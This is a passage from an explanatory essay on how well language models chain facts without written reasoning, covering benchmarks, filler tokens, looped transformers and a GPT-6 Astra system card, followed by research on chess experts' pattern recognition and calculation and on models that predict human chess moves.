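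Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in natural text could have the same effect. For famous facts this seems likely. Many texts mention Lennon's wife in passing while discussing his songs, which gives a model practice at using the marriage as a second step. The same texts connect "Imagine" to Yoko Ono directly, so the facts a model is most likely to chain are also the ones for which it has the best shortcuts. A fact that appears only in a few obscure documents provides neither the practice nor the shortcut, and a model that can recite it may still be unable to use it as the second step of an inference it doesn't write out.

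## How much reasoning current models do without writing it

To measure how well existing models chain facts from pretraining, researchers need questions whose subject and answer, unlike those of the "Imagine" question, don't appear together in the training text.

### Questions without shortcuts

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) presents such a test. It illustrates the problem with an unfinished sentence about where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, which ends at "the country of". The answer is the United States, because Johansson was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But a model can get this right without using her birth year, because Johansson is American and many texts mention her and the United States together. The United States is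 also a likely ending for any sentence that stops at "the country of".

For their own questions, they picked pairs of well-known facts that people rarely combine in writing. They left out subjects that reveal the bridge, such as the University of Washington. From about 100,000 candidates, they then removed every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. This collection, drawn from six public datasets, substituted for the models' actual training data, which most developers keep secret. The final test had 7,232 questions.

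Models differ in which answers they can guess, so the researchers filtered the questions separately for each model. They dropped a question if the model still answered it correctly when it said only "the year the person was born". They told the models to fill in the blank directly and discarded responses that wrote out the bridge ("1984, United States") or listed several candidates. Among the remaining questions where a model knows both facts separately, its score is the share it gets right.

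These precautions matter a great deal. On a similar set of questions without them, the average score was about three times as high.

### Countries and years

GPT-4o scored 7.6% on this test, compared with 92.8% when it could write out the steps. But scores depended heavily on the kind of bridge. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, GPT-4o scored 84.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6%. When the bridge was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born, GPT-4o scored 5.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7%.

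Questions about years make up 96% of the test, so they largely determine the overall score. The filter removed most of the questions that have a country as the bridge, leaving only 166.

Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because pretraining text more often presents facts about them together or in combination. This fits the finding that a network needs training in using a fact as a second step. Writers often refer to a country indirectly and then say something about it, but few have reason to mention who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born. Names may also help, since a university's name often suggests its country even without including the country's name, while hardly any name suggests a founding year.

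The researchers also followed OLMo 7B through its pretraining. Its training text is public, so they could check that no sequence contained both the subject and the answer. For 110 questions, the model knew both facts at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and for 12 of those it had learned the separate facts before it could combine them. One question was about the anthem of the country where the Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located, which is the Philippines. The numbers are small, but OLMo had been trained only to predict text at this stage, so prediction alone had taught it to chain some facts.

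### Chains linked by numbers

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used numbers as the intermediate answers in multi-step questions. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Texts about Tesla are unlikely to mention radon, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

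| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. If Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy with filler had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four as it did from two to three, it would have scored about 19%. Its accuracy fell more sharply than that, which suggests that it ran out of usable layers, although many of the four-hop questions also depend on obscure facts, such as the day of the month on which a Nobel laureate was born.

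Another of Greenblatt's comparisons shows how much harder it is to look up facts in sequence than in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to add two remembered numbers, such as someone's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it got 7.3% right. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36%. A network can look up both numbers in the same layers, but it can't look up the element until it has added them.

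Claude Opus 4.5 did much better when the prompt included a table of the possible facts for each hop. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, the model made no mistakes on two-hop or three-hop problems and got more than 75% of four-hop problems right. So retrieving stored facts partway through a chain gave the model much more trouble than the number of steps did.

The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off written reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply for it and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. This unusual format may have lowered its scores. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would have raised its scores.

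### What filler tokens can add

Filler tokens are placed before the answer and add no information about the question. In Greenblatt's test, they were the numbers from 1 to 300. The network runs all its layers on each filler token and can use the question and the earlier filler when it does. This gives the model hundreds of extra positions where it can look up facts and store intermediate results.

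Filler tokens, such as dots, cannot lengthen the longest chain of dependent operations. If the network computes a result in layer 40 at one filler token, later tokens can use it only in the layers above 40. Writing out a step makes its result available to later tokens from the first layer, but a dot can't do this because it is the same whatever the network has computed.

Filler did not help earlier models. A 2023 study that replaced written reasoning with dots in commercial models found no benefit, according to Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and found gains on all four of their tasks:

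| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a remembered one | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Add two remembered numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter from an unnamed city or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense because the model cannot use the question when processing tokens that come before it.

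Filler improves results on equations even though each equation depends on the one before it and filler adds no depth. The models must therefore already have had enough layers for the whole chain but used them unreliably. Brauer and colleagues read DeepSeek V3's internal states with the logit lens and found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers with and without filler. With filler, the values were spread over more tokens. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So filler seems to give the model more tokens for its usual single-pass computation, though this comparison covers only one task.

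When DeepSeek V3 added two remembered numbers, the first was readable at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

To test whether the answer depends on these states, the researchers copied the states at the dots from one problem into another with the same given number but a different remembered one. The first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases. The states at the dots therefore affect the answer, but the model also relies on other information.

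Ordinary text doesn't put 300 numbers between a question and its answer, so Gemini 3 Pro's scores without filler, 46% and 18%, are a better guide to how well it could predict a conclusion in such text. However, any words between the question and the conclusion could also act as filler.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model, released in September 2026, can do far more than its predecessors without written reasoning. The card includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models solved competition mathematics problems without writing out steps. Astra's success rate fell to 50% on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data included some of the problems.

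Subramani reduced that risk by making up many of the questions in a set of 24 prompts, and ran each prompt at least 20 times on both models. Four of the questions end by asking the model to take the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The city is Belgrade, whose airport is named after Nikola Tesla. "Tesla" has five letters, and element 5 is boron. The longer versions don't name Belgrade, so the model first has to identify the city.

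| How the question refers to Belgrade | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The four versions end with the same wording and have the same answer, so a model that guessed from that wording should do about equally well on all four. Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, which suggests that it was working through the chain. The service reported no reasoning tokens, and the output was a single word.

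This is still only one chain of facts, and its author chose it as one of the most instructive. Running a question 50 times shows how consistently the model answers it, but not how many other chains it could handle. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Both models failed every time on a message in a simple cipher that they had to work out from one example.

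*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested the model more broadly, on 37 benchmarks from Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That earlier study found that the length of task models can do without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. The Astra paper compares the model with GPT-5.5, which came before Sol.

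| Test, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains of up to ten hops | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

The perfect score on ten hops is not that remarkable, because lookup tasks normally print the links in the prompt, where the doubling trick described earlier could cover ten hops in as few as five layers. The Danube question is harder per hop because the model has to retrieve each fact from its weights. Scores on Sudoku and KenKen may have improved so little because these puzzles can require many deductions in a row, each depending on the ones before.

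The mathematics problems appear to be a set from Greenblatt (2025), *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, which describes them as easy. Filler raised Astra's score on them by up to 12 points. The evaluators also gave Astra a different system prompt from the one used for earlier models. This prompt helped to get immediate answers, so it could account for part of Astra's lead.

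Astra is estimated to succeed half the time on tasks 15 to 40 minutes long, but this figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the benchmarks, so the estimate includes ten imaginary ones with much longer tasks, all of which Astra was assumed to fail. Without these, the estimate was 2.5 hours.

Nobody seems to have published comparable results for the models released since, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

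### Looped transformers

A possible explanation for Astra's jump is that it runs some of its layers more than once for each token. This design is called a looped transformer. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs through all 22 of its layers, then feeds the result through them again. It needs about as much computation as a model with 44 layers, but its layers take up only half as much memory.

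Looping could be especially useful for chaining facts. A looped transformer can find Lennon on the first pass and his wife on the second, so it needs only one copy of each fact, while an ordinary transformer needs two. Back-patching imitates looping by copying a late state into an early layer. Unlike filler, looping allows a longer chain of dependent operations.

Raschka describes a 2025 study in which looping barely changed how much information a network could memorize but improved its results on multi-step mathematics. More loops aren't always better. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) notes that one model with 3.5 billion parameters used an average of 32 loops in training, while the largest looped model in the published research, with 20 billion, uses two.

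OpenAI has said little about Astra's design. The technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses looping. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers criticized the coverage and said the company had limited its use of looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that a model could reach twice GPT-4's depth either by looping or by having twice as many ordinary layers.

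Subramani thinks looping is a plausible cause, because it gives the network several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. A rough calculation shows that a modest increase in depth might be enough. Research by Ward and colleagues suggested that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without written reasoning. On that basis, doubling the depth would let a model handle tasks about six times as long, and the institute's figures for Sol and Astra differ by a factor of 8.6. But the 1.3 is uncertain, repeated layers may help less than new ones, and OpenAI has not said whether Astra is deeper than Sol.

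Gizmodo reports that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals to the model's greater intelligence rather than its architecture. That doesn't explain how a more intelligent model fits more steps into one forward pass. Better training data could have given Astra more facts it can use as second steps, or later training could have taught it to combine such facts. To separate the effects of training from those of looping, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of the model that differ only in looping.

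### The part that prediction taught

Astra's scores measure a finished product, and text prediction was only part of its training. After pretraining, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to train its models to reason in writing before they answer. That training might also improve how well they reason without writing, for example by teaching them to do in one pass what they have often done step by step.

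Brauer and colleagues note that Kimi K2 had no reinforcement learning for written reasoning, while its successor, Kimi K2.5, did. Without filler or written steps, K2.5 got 39% right when adding two remembered numbers, compared with 27% for K2, and 31% on the equations, compared with 18%. This hints that reinforcement learning helped, but it may not account for the whole gain, since the two models may differ in other ways. K2 also had some training beyond prediction, because its developers had taught it to follow instructions.

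OLMo's 13 correct answers out of 110 are better evidence of what prediction alone can teach, but OLMo is small and far behind current models. Testing a large model on Greenblatt's questions at the end of pretraining, and again after its later training, would give a clearer answer.

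## What human experts do when they choose a move

The multi-hop questions have a known chain of steps, such as Belgrade to Tesla to boron, but a game record doesn't show how a grandmaster arrived at "Rxd7". The player may have worked through a dozen variations or seen the move at once.

Asking players how they chose a move doesn't settle the question, because people often can't accurately explain their decisions (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009). A player who simply saw the move may later give a sound justification that played no part in finding it.

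### What masters see on the board

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud while they chose a move. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), a revised translation of his 1946 book, he asked why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. In his records, masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, and to a similar depth, but the moves they considered were better. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, cites de Groot's remark that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

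Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to measure what a master takes in during those seconds. They showed positions to a master, a good tournament player (Class A) and a beginner for five seconds each, then had them rebuild each position from memory. The first set of positions came from the middle of games and had about 25 pieces each. Some were taken halfway through an exchange, which confused the master, so Chase and Simon added a second set without such positions.

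| Player | Pieces placed correctly, first set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 62% | 81% |
| Class A player | 34% | 49% |
| Beginner | 18% | 33% |

When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master did not have a better memory in general. He also did not rely on remembering particular games. He recognized four of the nine positions in his second set but recalled them only slightly better than the others (83% against 79%).

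Chase and Simon concluded that the master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but one item can be a whole group. The timing supported this conclusion. Players put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more, and Chase and Simon took each burst to be one chunk.

With only one player at each level, the exact percentages don't mean much. Later experiments found that strong players do keep a small advantage on random boards. Remembering a position is also a different task from choosing a move in it.

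Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, linked patterns to moves with if-then rules, which psychologists call productions. The "if" part is a familiar pattern, and the "then" part is a plausible move or plan. He described intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On his account, a master recognizes a promising move the way we recognize a friend, at once but without being able to list the features that let us do it.

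Some evidence for such rules comes from the mistakes they cause. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) cites experiments in which players tended to choose a longer, stereotyped route to checkmate when a shorter but unusual one was available. A player who searched all the short lines first would have found the shorter mate.

Gobet and Simon also revised the theory. Chase and Simon had thought that chunks contained at most six or seven pieces, but their players picked up real pieces and could hold only a limited number in one hand. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer screen, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces. In the revised theory, frequently recurring chunks develop into templates, with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A template for a common opening might fix the pawns and the castled king,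 and leave a slot for the position of a bishop.

### How practiced steps merge into one rule

Chase and Simon wrote that slow, deliberate reasoning turns into fast perception over years of practice. Their experiment could not show this, because it compared three players at a single point in time and did not follow anyone's learning. The psychologist John Anderson proposed a mechanism in which people first solve problems in a new field by applying general methods to the facts they know about it, and then build specialized rules from those solutions (Anderson, 1985).

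Anderson called the process knowledge compilation. It puts facts directly into the rules that use them and merges rules that follow one another. Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, explain a later version with an example about adding three numbers. A beginner needs three rules:

1. To add three numbers, ask memory for the sum of the first two.
2. When that sum arrives, ask memory for the sum of it and the third number.
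3. When the second sum arrives, give it as the answer.

Suppose the numbers are 1, 2 and 3. The sum of 1 and 2 is retrieved from memory as 3. Merging the first two rules builds this result into the new rule, so it no longer has to be retrieved: "To add 1, 2 and a third number, retrieve the sum of 3 and the third number from memory." Merging this with the last rule gives "To add 1, 2 and 3, answer 6." Someone who uses this rule no longer computes 1 + 2, even silently.

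Anderson gave up his original version, partly for lack of evidence and partly because it produced faulty rules that could trap a simulation in an endless loop. It could also produce a single rule for adding any three numbers in one step, which people can't do even after long practice. In the later version, the merged rule contains the specific result of each memory retrieval, so it covers fewer cases than the rules it came from. People would therefore merge rules only for cases they meet often. Taatgen and Lee suggest that most of us have a rule for 1 + 2 + 3 but not for 9 + 3 + 4.

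A chess player might compile a rule in the same way. A beginner notices that the enemy king is trapped behind its own pawns, recalls that a rook on the back rank would give check, and verifies that no piece can capture the rook or block it. After many such games, the sight of the trapped king suggests the rook move directly. If the merged rule leaves out the verification, the move will also come to mind when a defender guards the square. Taatgen and Lee describe a similar error in a simulated air traffic control task, where one successful landing of a DC-10 on the short runway can turn into a rule to land every DC-10 there, although the weather sometimes forbids it.

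A player can also learn the rook move from a book without working it out. On Simon's account, the player needs a large store of patterns with moves attached, but need not have reasoned from the patterns to the moves. The player may therefore never have done the reasoning that led to the move in the book.

### The case for calculation

Dennis Holding, a psychologist who studied chess skill, thought that the recognition account left out most of what players do. He argued that players choose a move by searching ahead and evaluating the results, guided by general knowledge. He objected that small chunks, many of them made up of pawns, suggest few specific moves, and that a pattern on the current board can't indicate what to do three moves later.

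Gobet and Simon answered that players also recognize patterns during the search. A player imagines a move, and familiar patterns in the resulting position suggest the next move to consider. Chase and Simon had already written this in 1973, so the two sides were closer than they seemed. Gobet and Simon also accepted that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, though not more widely.

One of Holding's experiments is harder to reconcile with recognition. He and Reynolds had players of different strengths study random positions. Stronger players remembered the positions no better, but they searched more effectively for the best move. Gobet and Simon replied that a memory test on the starting position doesn't show which patterns appear later in the search. That is true, but nobody showed that familiar patterns did appear, and a random position usually still looks strange after a few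 moves.

Researchers have also tried to separate recognition from calculation by giving players less time, since recognition is much faster. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, looked at Garry Kasparov's results when he played several strong opponents at once. His rating in these games was only slightly below his tournament rating, and they concluded that recognition matters much more than planning at the highest level.

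The drop was about 100 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player with a 100-point advantage can expect to win about 64% of the time. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubt that Kasparov would have called the drop slight, since it would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth at the time, and to about sixtieth by 2007.

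Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared players' ratings with their results in blitz, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, although blitz allows less than 5% of the normal time. So much the same people win at both speeds, but they may all play much worse in blitz, because the ranking would stay the same if everyone got worse by the same amount. Blitz players also calculate on some moves. Chang and Lane (2018), in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience*, cite their own earlier finding that players in fast games make most moves very quickly and save their time for the important ones.

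Chabris and Hearst used a chess program to count blunders by the same top grandmasters in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds. They generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games. In blindfold games, where they could not see the position and played at about the rapid speed, they made 7.63, which was not reliably different from the rapid rate.

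Chabris and Hearst considered the increase in the blunder rate from 5.02 to 6.85 substantial. Gobet considered it small, because the players had lost more than five-sixths of their time and made only 36.5% more blunders. He argued that the increase should have been larger if search were the key to skill.

The number of variations grows faster with depth than this argument allows for. If a player considers three moves at each turn, six times as much thinking adds only about 1.6 half-moves of depth (log₃ 6), so even a player who relied entirely on calculation would lose little depth in a rapid game. Gobet himself notes that games between top players are decided more by accumulated small errors than by blunders, and the count doesn't include these small errors.

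Van Harreveld and colleagues found that rating differences predicted the winner less well in faster games, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. They infer that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Faster play could also have this effect by making results more random, for example when a player runs out of time in a won position.

A more direct method is to vary the time players have for a single decision, as Moxley and colleagues did in 2012 with expert players and complex positions. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) reports that the experts did better when they thought for longer than when they followed their first intuition. So for experts in difficult positions, deliberation does more than confirm their first idea. A strong player's first idea still has some value, but for players with somewhat lower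 ratings, Raab and colleagues found no clear advantage in quality for the first move that came to mind.

### Planning depth grows with practice

It is hard to tell from a chess move how far ahead the player looked. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore used a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by its visible features, such as three pieces in a row, then explores the most promising continuations. It also leaves out some features at random to mimic human inattention.

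Thirty people played five sessions each and gained about 90 Elo points. According to the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 points of the gain and fewer overlooked features for 46. The players did not get better at judging how much each feature was worth. Planning depth also increased among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. These users started out worse at judging the features, and they did improve at it.

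The estimates of search depth depend on the model, which gave typical depths of four to six moves, more than the players reported. A version that stopped searching once its choice was unlikely to change gave lower estimates, but depth still rose with practice. The players were also beginners at an unfamiliar game, where a few simple features help a lot. Chess masters have spent years learning patterns that nobody could learn in five sessions.

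Van Opheusden and colleagues consider their result compatible with a role for recognition. The better players were also better at rebuilding the features that the model uses to judge a position. If they recognize those features faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and look further ahead. In another experiment, people given more time per move planned more deeply but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

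### Knowing when to calculate

Since calculation takes time, an expert also has to decide which positions deserve it. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied this in more than 12 million games. For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose a move after looking one half-move ahead, and another after a much deeper search of about 15. They defined the benefit of calculation as

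ΔU = U(m_deep) − U(m_quick)

Here U is the deep search's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

Players thought longer where the benefit was greater. In ten-minute games, they took about 6.7 seconds longer on positions with a benefit of 0.4 than on positions with none. The link was weak, with correlations within a game of only about 0.1 to 0.2. It was stronger for better players, so part of their skill may lie in thinking longer where it helps more. Players also thought longer when the quick evaluation was unreliable, even if the deeper search confirmed the first move.

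### Where intuition deserves trust

Kahneman, who had long studied how intuitive judgments go wrong, and Klein, who had long studied experts with excellent intuitions, expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that visible cues predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, specify that learning them takes immediate and accurate feedback. An expert's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable guide to whether it is right.

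Chess meets both conditions well, but Kahneman's early work in the Israeli army did not. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed, but results from the training school showed his assessments had almost no value. A model trained on such assessments could learn to predict them accurately and still be unable to predict who would make a good officer, because it would be trained to match the assessor's judgments and not the outcomes.

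A model that imitates an expert can also be more accurate than the expert. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time and people don't. However, each formula keeps any consistent bias in the clinician's judgments and recovers none of the reasoning behind them.

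An imitator also needs the cues that the expert used. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they could not say how. Detailed interviews revealed the signs they were responding to, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. If nurses' notes record the suspicion but not the signs, a reader cannot learn to see those signs from the notes, however many there are. Chess records omit far fewer cues, because anyone can reconstruct the whole board from the moves.

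### What an imitator would have to acquire

If experts only recognized moves, an imitator would need a large store of patterns with moves attached. Gobet and Simon accept an estimate that a chess expert knows 10,000 to 100,000 such patterns, called chunks. Each chunk is tied to particular squares, so the same group of pieces elsewhere on the board requires another chunk. Game records are good material for learning chunks because they pair each move with the position that prompted it. The imitator would acquire a compiled skill, with no missing reasoning to recover.

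To the extent that experts calculate, the imitator also has to propose moves, keep track of the imagined board, judge where each line leads and compare the results. Game records are poor material for learning this procedure because they contain only its final result, the move played, like an answer printed without its working.

The evidence suggests that experts combine pattern recognition with calculation, and that patterns supply many of the moves they calculate. In Gobet's computer simulation of a player near grandmaster level, 85% of the moves considered during look-ahead came from chunks and templates, which are patterns stored in memory, and the other 15% came from general rules of thumb. Good candidate moves reduce the number of lines that a player, or an imitator, has to follow.

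A model that imitates such a player also needs a way to tell when to calculate, or at least when the obvious move is likely to be wrong. It would have to infer this from the position, because printed game records seldom include thinking times. When calculation would only confirm the expert's first idea, a model that never looks ahead can predict the move just as well. Learning to calculate therefore improves the model's predictions only in positions where calculation changes the expert's move.

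## How well models predict the moves of strong players

Researchers have trained networks on millions of games from online chess sites to predict the moves people play. If such a network predicts better when given the results of a search, it was missing something that search supplies.

### Why no model can match every move

Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move matches the player's. Some also report the loss, calculated the same way as for text.

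Suppose 100 players with the same rating reach the same position. Fifty take on d7 with the rook, 30 push a pawn and 20 move the king. A model that sees only the position and the rating can match at most 50 of these moves. Its lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the players' choices:

H = −Σ p ln p = 1.03 nats

If strong players in a position choose three moves 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model reaches the minimum average loss, 1.03 nats, by giving those moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that gives them 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 has the same accuracy, but its loss is 1.86 nats. The loss therefore also measures how well a model predicts the less common choices.

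More information can raise the limit on accuracy. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) gave a small network the last 20 moves of the game as well as the position, which raised its accuracy by 5.2 points from about 47.6%. Adding information about the clock raised it another 2.4 points, to 55.2%. So some errors that might look like a failure to calculate come from missing context. The gains may be unusually large because the version with only the position was weak.

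### Prediction without search

The most accurate general predictor of human moves is Maia-3 (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026), a model trained on blitz games from the chess site Lichess. It takes the current position, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings as input. It then computes a probability for each move in a single forward pass through eight layers, without search.

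Its main competitor is Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024). Allie processes a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model does with words, and can also use search. The table compares the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. The test excludes opening moves, which are easy to memorize, and moves made when time was short.

| Model | Sees earlier moves or positions | Uses search | Moves matched |
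|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | Yes | No | 57.1% |
| Allie | Yes | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie | Yes | No | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | No | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | No | No | 52.0% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched more human moves than Maia-2, a specialist chess network. GPT-3.5 received the game's previous moves in ordinary chess notation, and this history gave it an advantage.

Maia-3 improved most at predicting very strong players' moves, where it beat earlier models without search by up to 5 points. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weaker players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50% however good the model is. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to model. In line with this, giving the model earlier positions helped most with weak players, while using a larger network helped most with strong ones. The larger network may do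 more calculation internally or may just have learned more patterns, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

### Search that stays close to human play

A model can predict strong players' moves fairly well and still play much worse than they do. Zhang and colleagues had versions of the chess model Allie play thousands of games against people on Lichess. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie without search performed like a player rated 2136, even though the researchers had set it to play at its opponents' level. With search it performed at 2528, although search raised its accuracy at predicting human moves by only 0.2 percentage points.

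These results are compatible because a few moves can decide a game. If a model copies 30 ordinary moves and then misses a tactic that a strong player would have seen, its accuracy barely falls, but it loses the game. Some of the shortfall arose because Allie chose moves at random according to their predicted probabilities. When it always played its most probable move, its performance rose to 2260, which is still 240 points too low.

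Allie's search explores continuations using the network's predictions of human moves and of who will win. The number of continuations depends on how long the network predicts a person would think. A search that used the same average computation but spread it evenly over all moves reached a rating of only 2318. This supports the idea that part of a strong player's skill is knowing when to calculate.

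In an earlier experiment, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a similar search to the original Maia networks. Their search approximately maximizes

Σ Q(a) · π(a) − λ · D(τ ‖ π)

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, τ(a) is the probability the imitation network gives that move, and π(a) is its probability after the search. D measures how far π is from τ, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. A very large λ leaves the network's predictions unchanged, while a very small one selects the move the search values most.

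| Players predicted | Network alone | Best search setting | Weakest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search improved the predictions, and in chess they improved more for higher-rated players. The search also made the networks stronger. With some settings, a network with search won more than 90% of games against the network alone and still predicted human moves better. When the penalty was too weak, accuracy fell below that of the network alone, because the search chose good moves that people don't play.

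In a more recent study, however, adding tree search made a model worse at predicting strong players' moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the 20th century, including Fischer and Kasparov. The adapted network matched 45.5% of their moves on average, but only 26.3% with a tree search of 100 simulations per move.

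The researchers attribute the drop to the search exploring more widely. Wider exploration can't be the whole explanation, because Jacob and colleagues tried settings that gave search a similar or greater weight and never lost more than about 4 points. Maia-2's estimates of who is winning may be too unreliable to guide a search in games at this level. Giving more weight to the network's own predictions should have prevented most of the drop, because with enough weight on them the search returns the network's first choice.

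Sogliuzzo and colleagues also compared the overall distribution of the model's moves with each player's, after compressing the positions before and after every move onto a 15-by-15 grid. Search brought the model's distribution closer to the players', reducing the average divergence from 0.141 to 0.101, but they warn that the search and the compression may simply have smoothed the distributions. This result doesn't show that search recovered the players' reasoning, because a model can have the right mix of moves overall and still choose the wrong one in most positions.

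Search can also serve to estimate how much people calculate. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of search behind each move as a hidden variable:

P(move | position) = Σ_β P(β | player group) · P(move | position, β)

where β is the number of search steps. The amount of search that best explained the moves grew with the players' ratings and with the time they had. This fits the evidence that stronger players look further ahead, but it assumes that people's calculation resembles the program's search.

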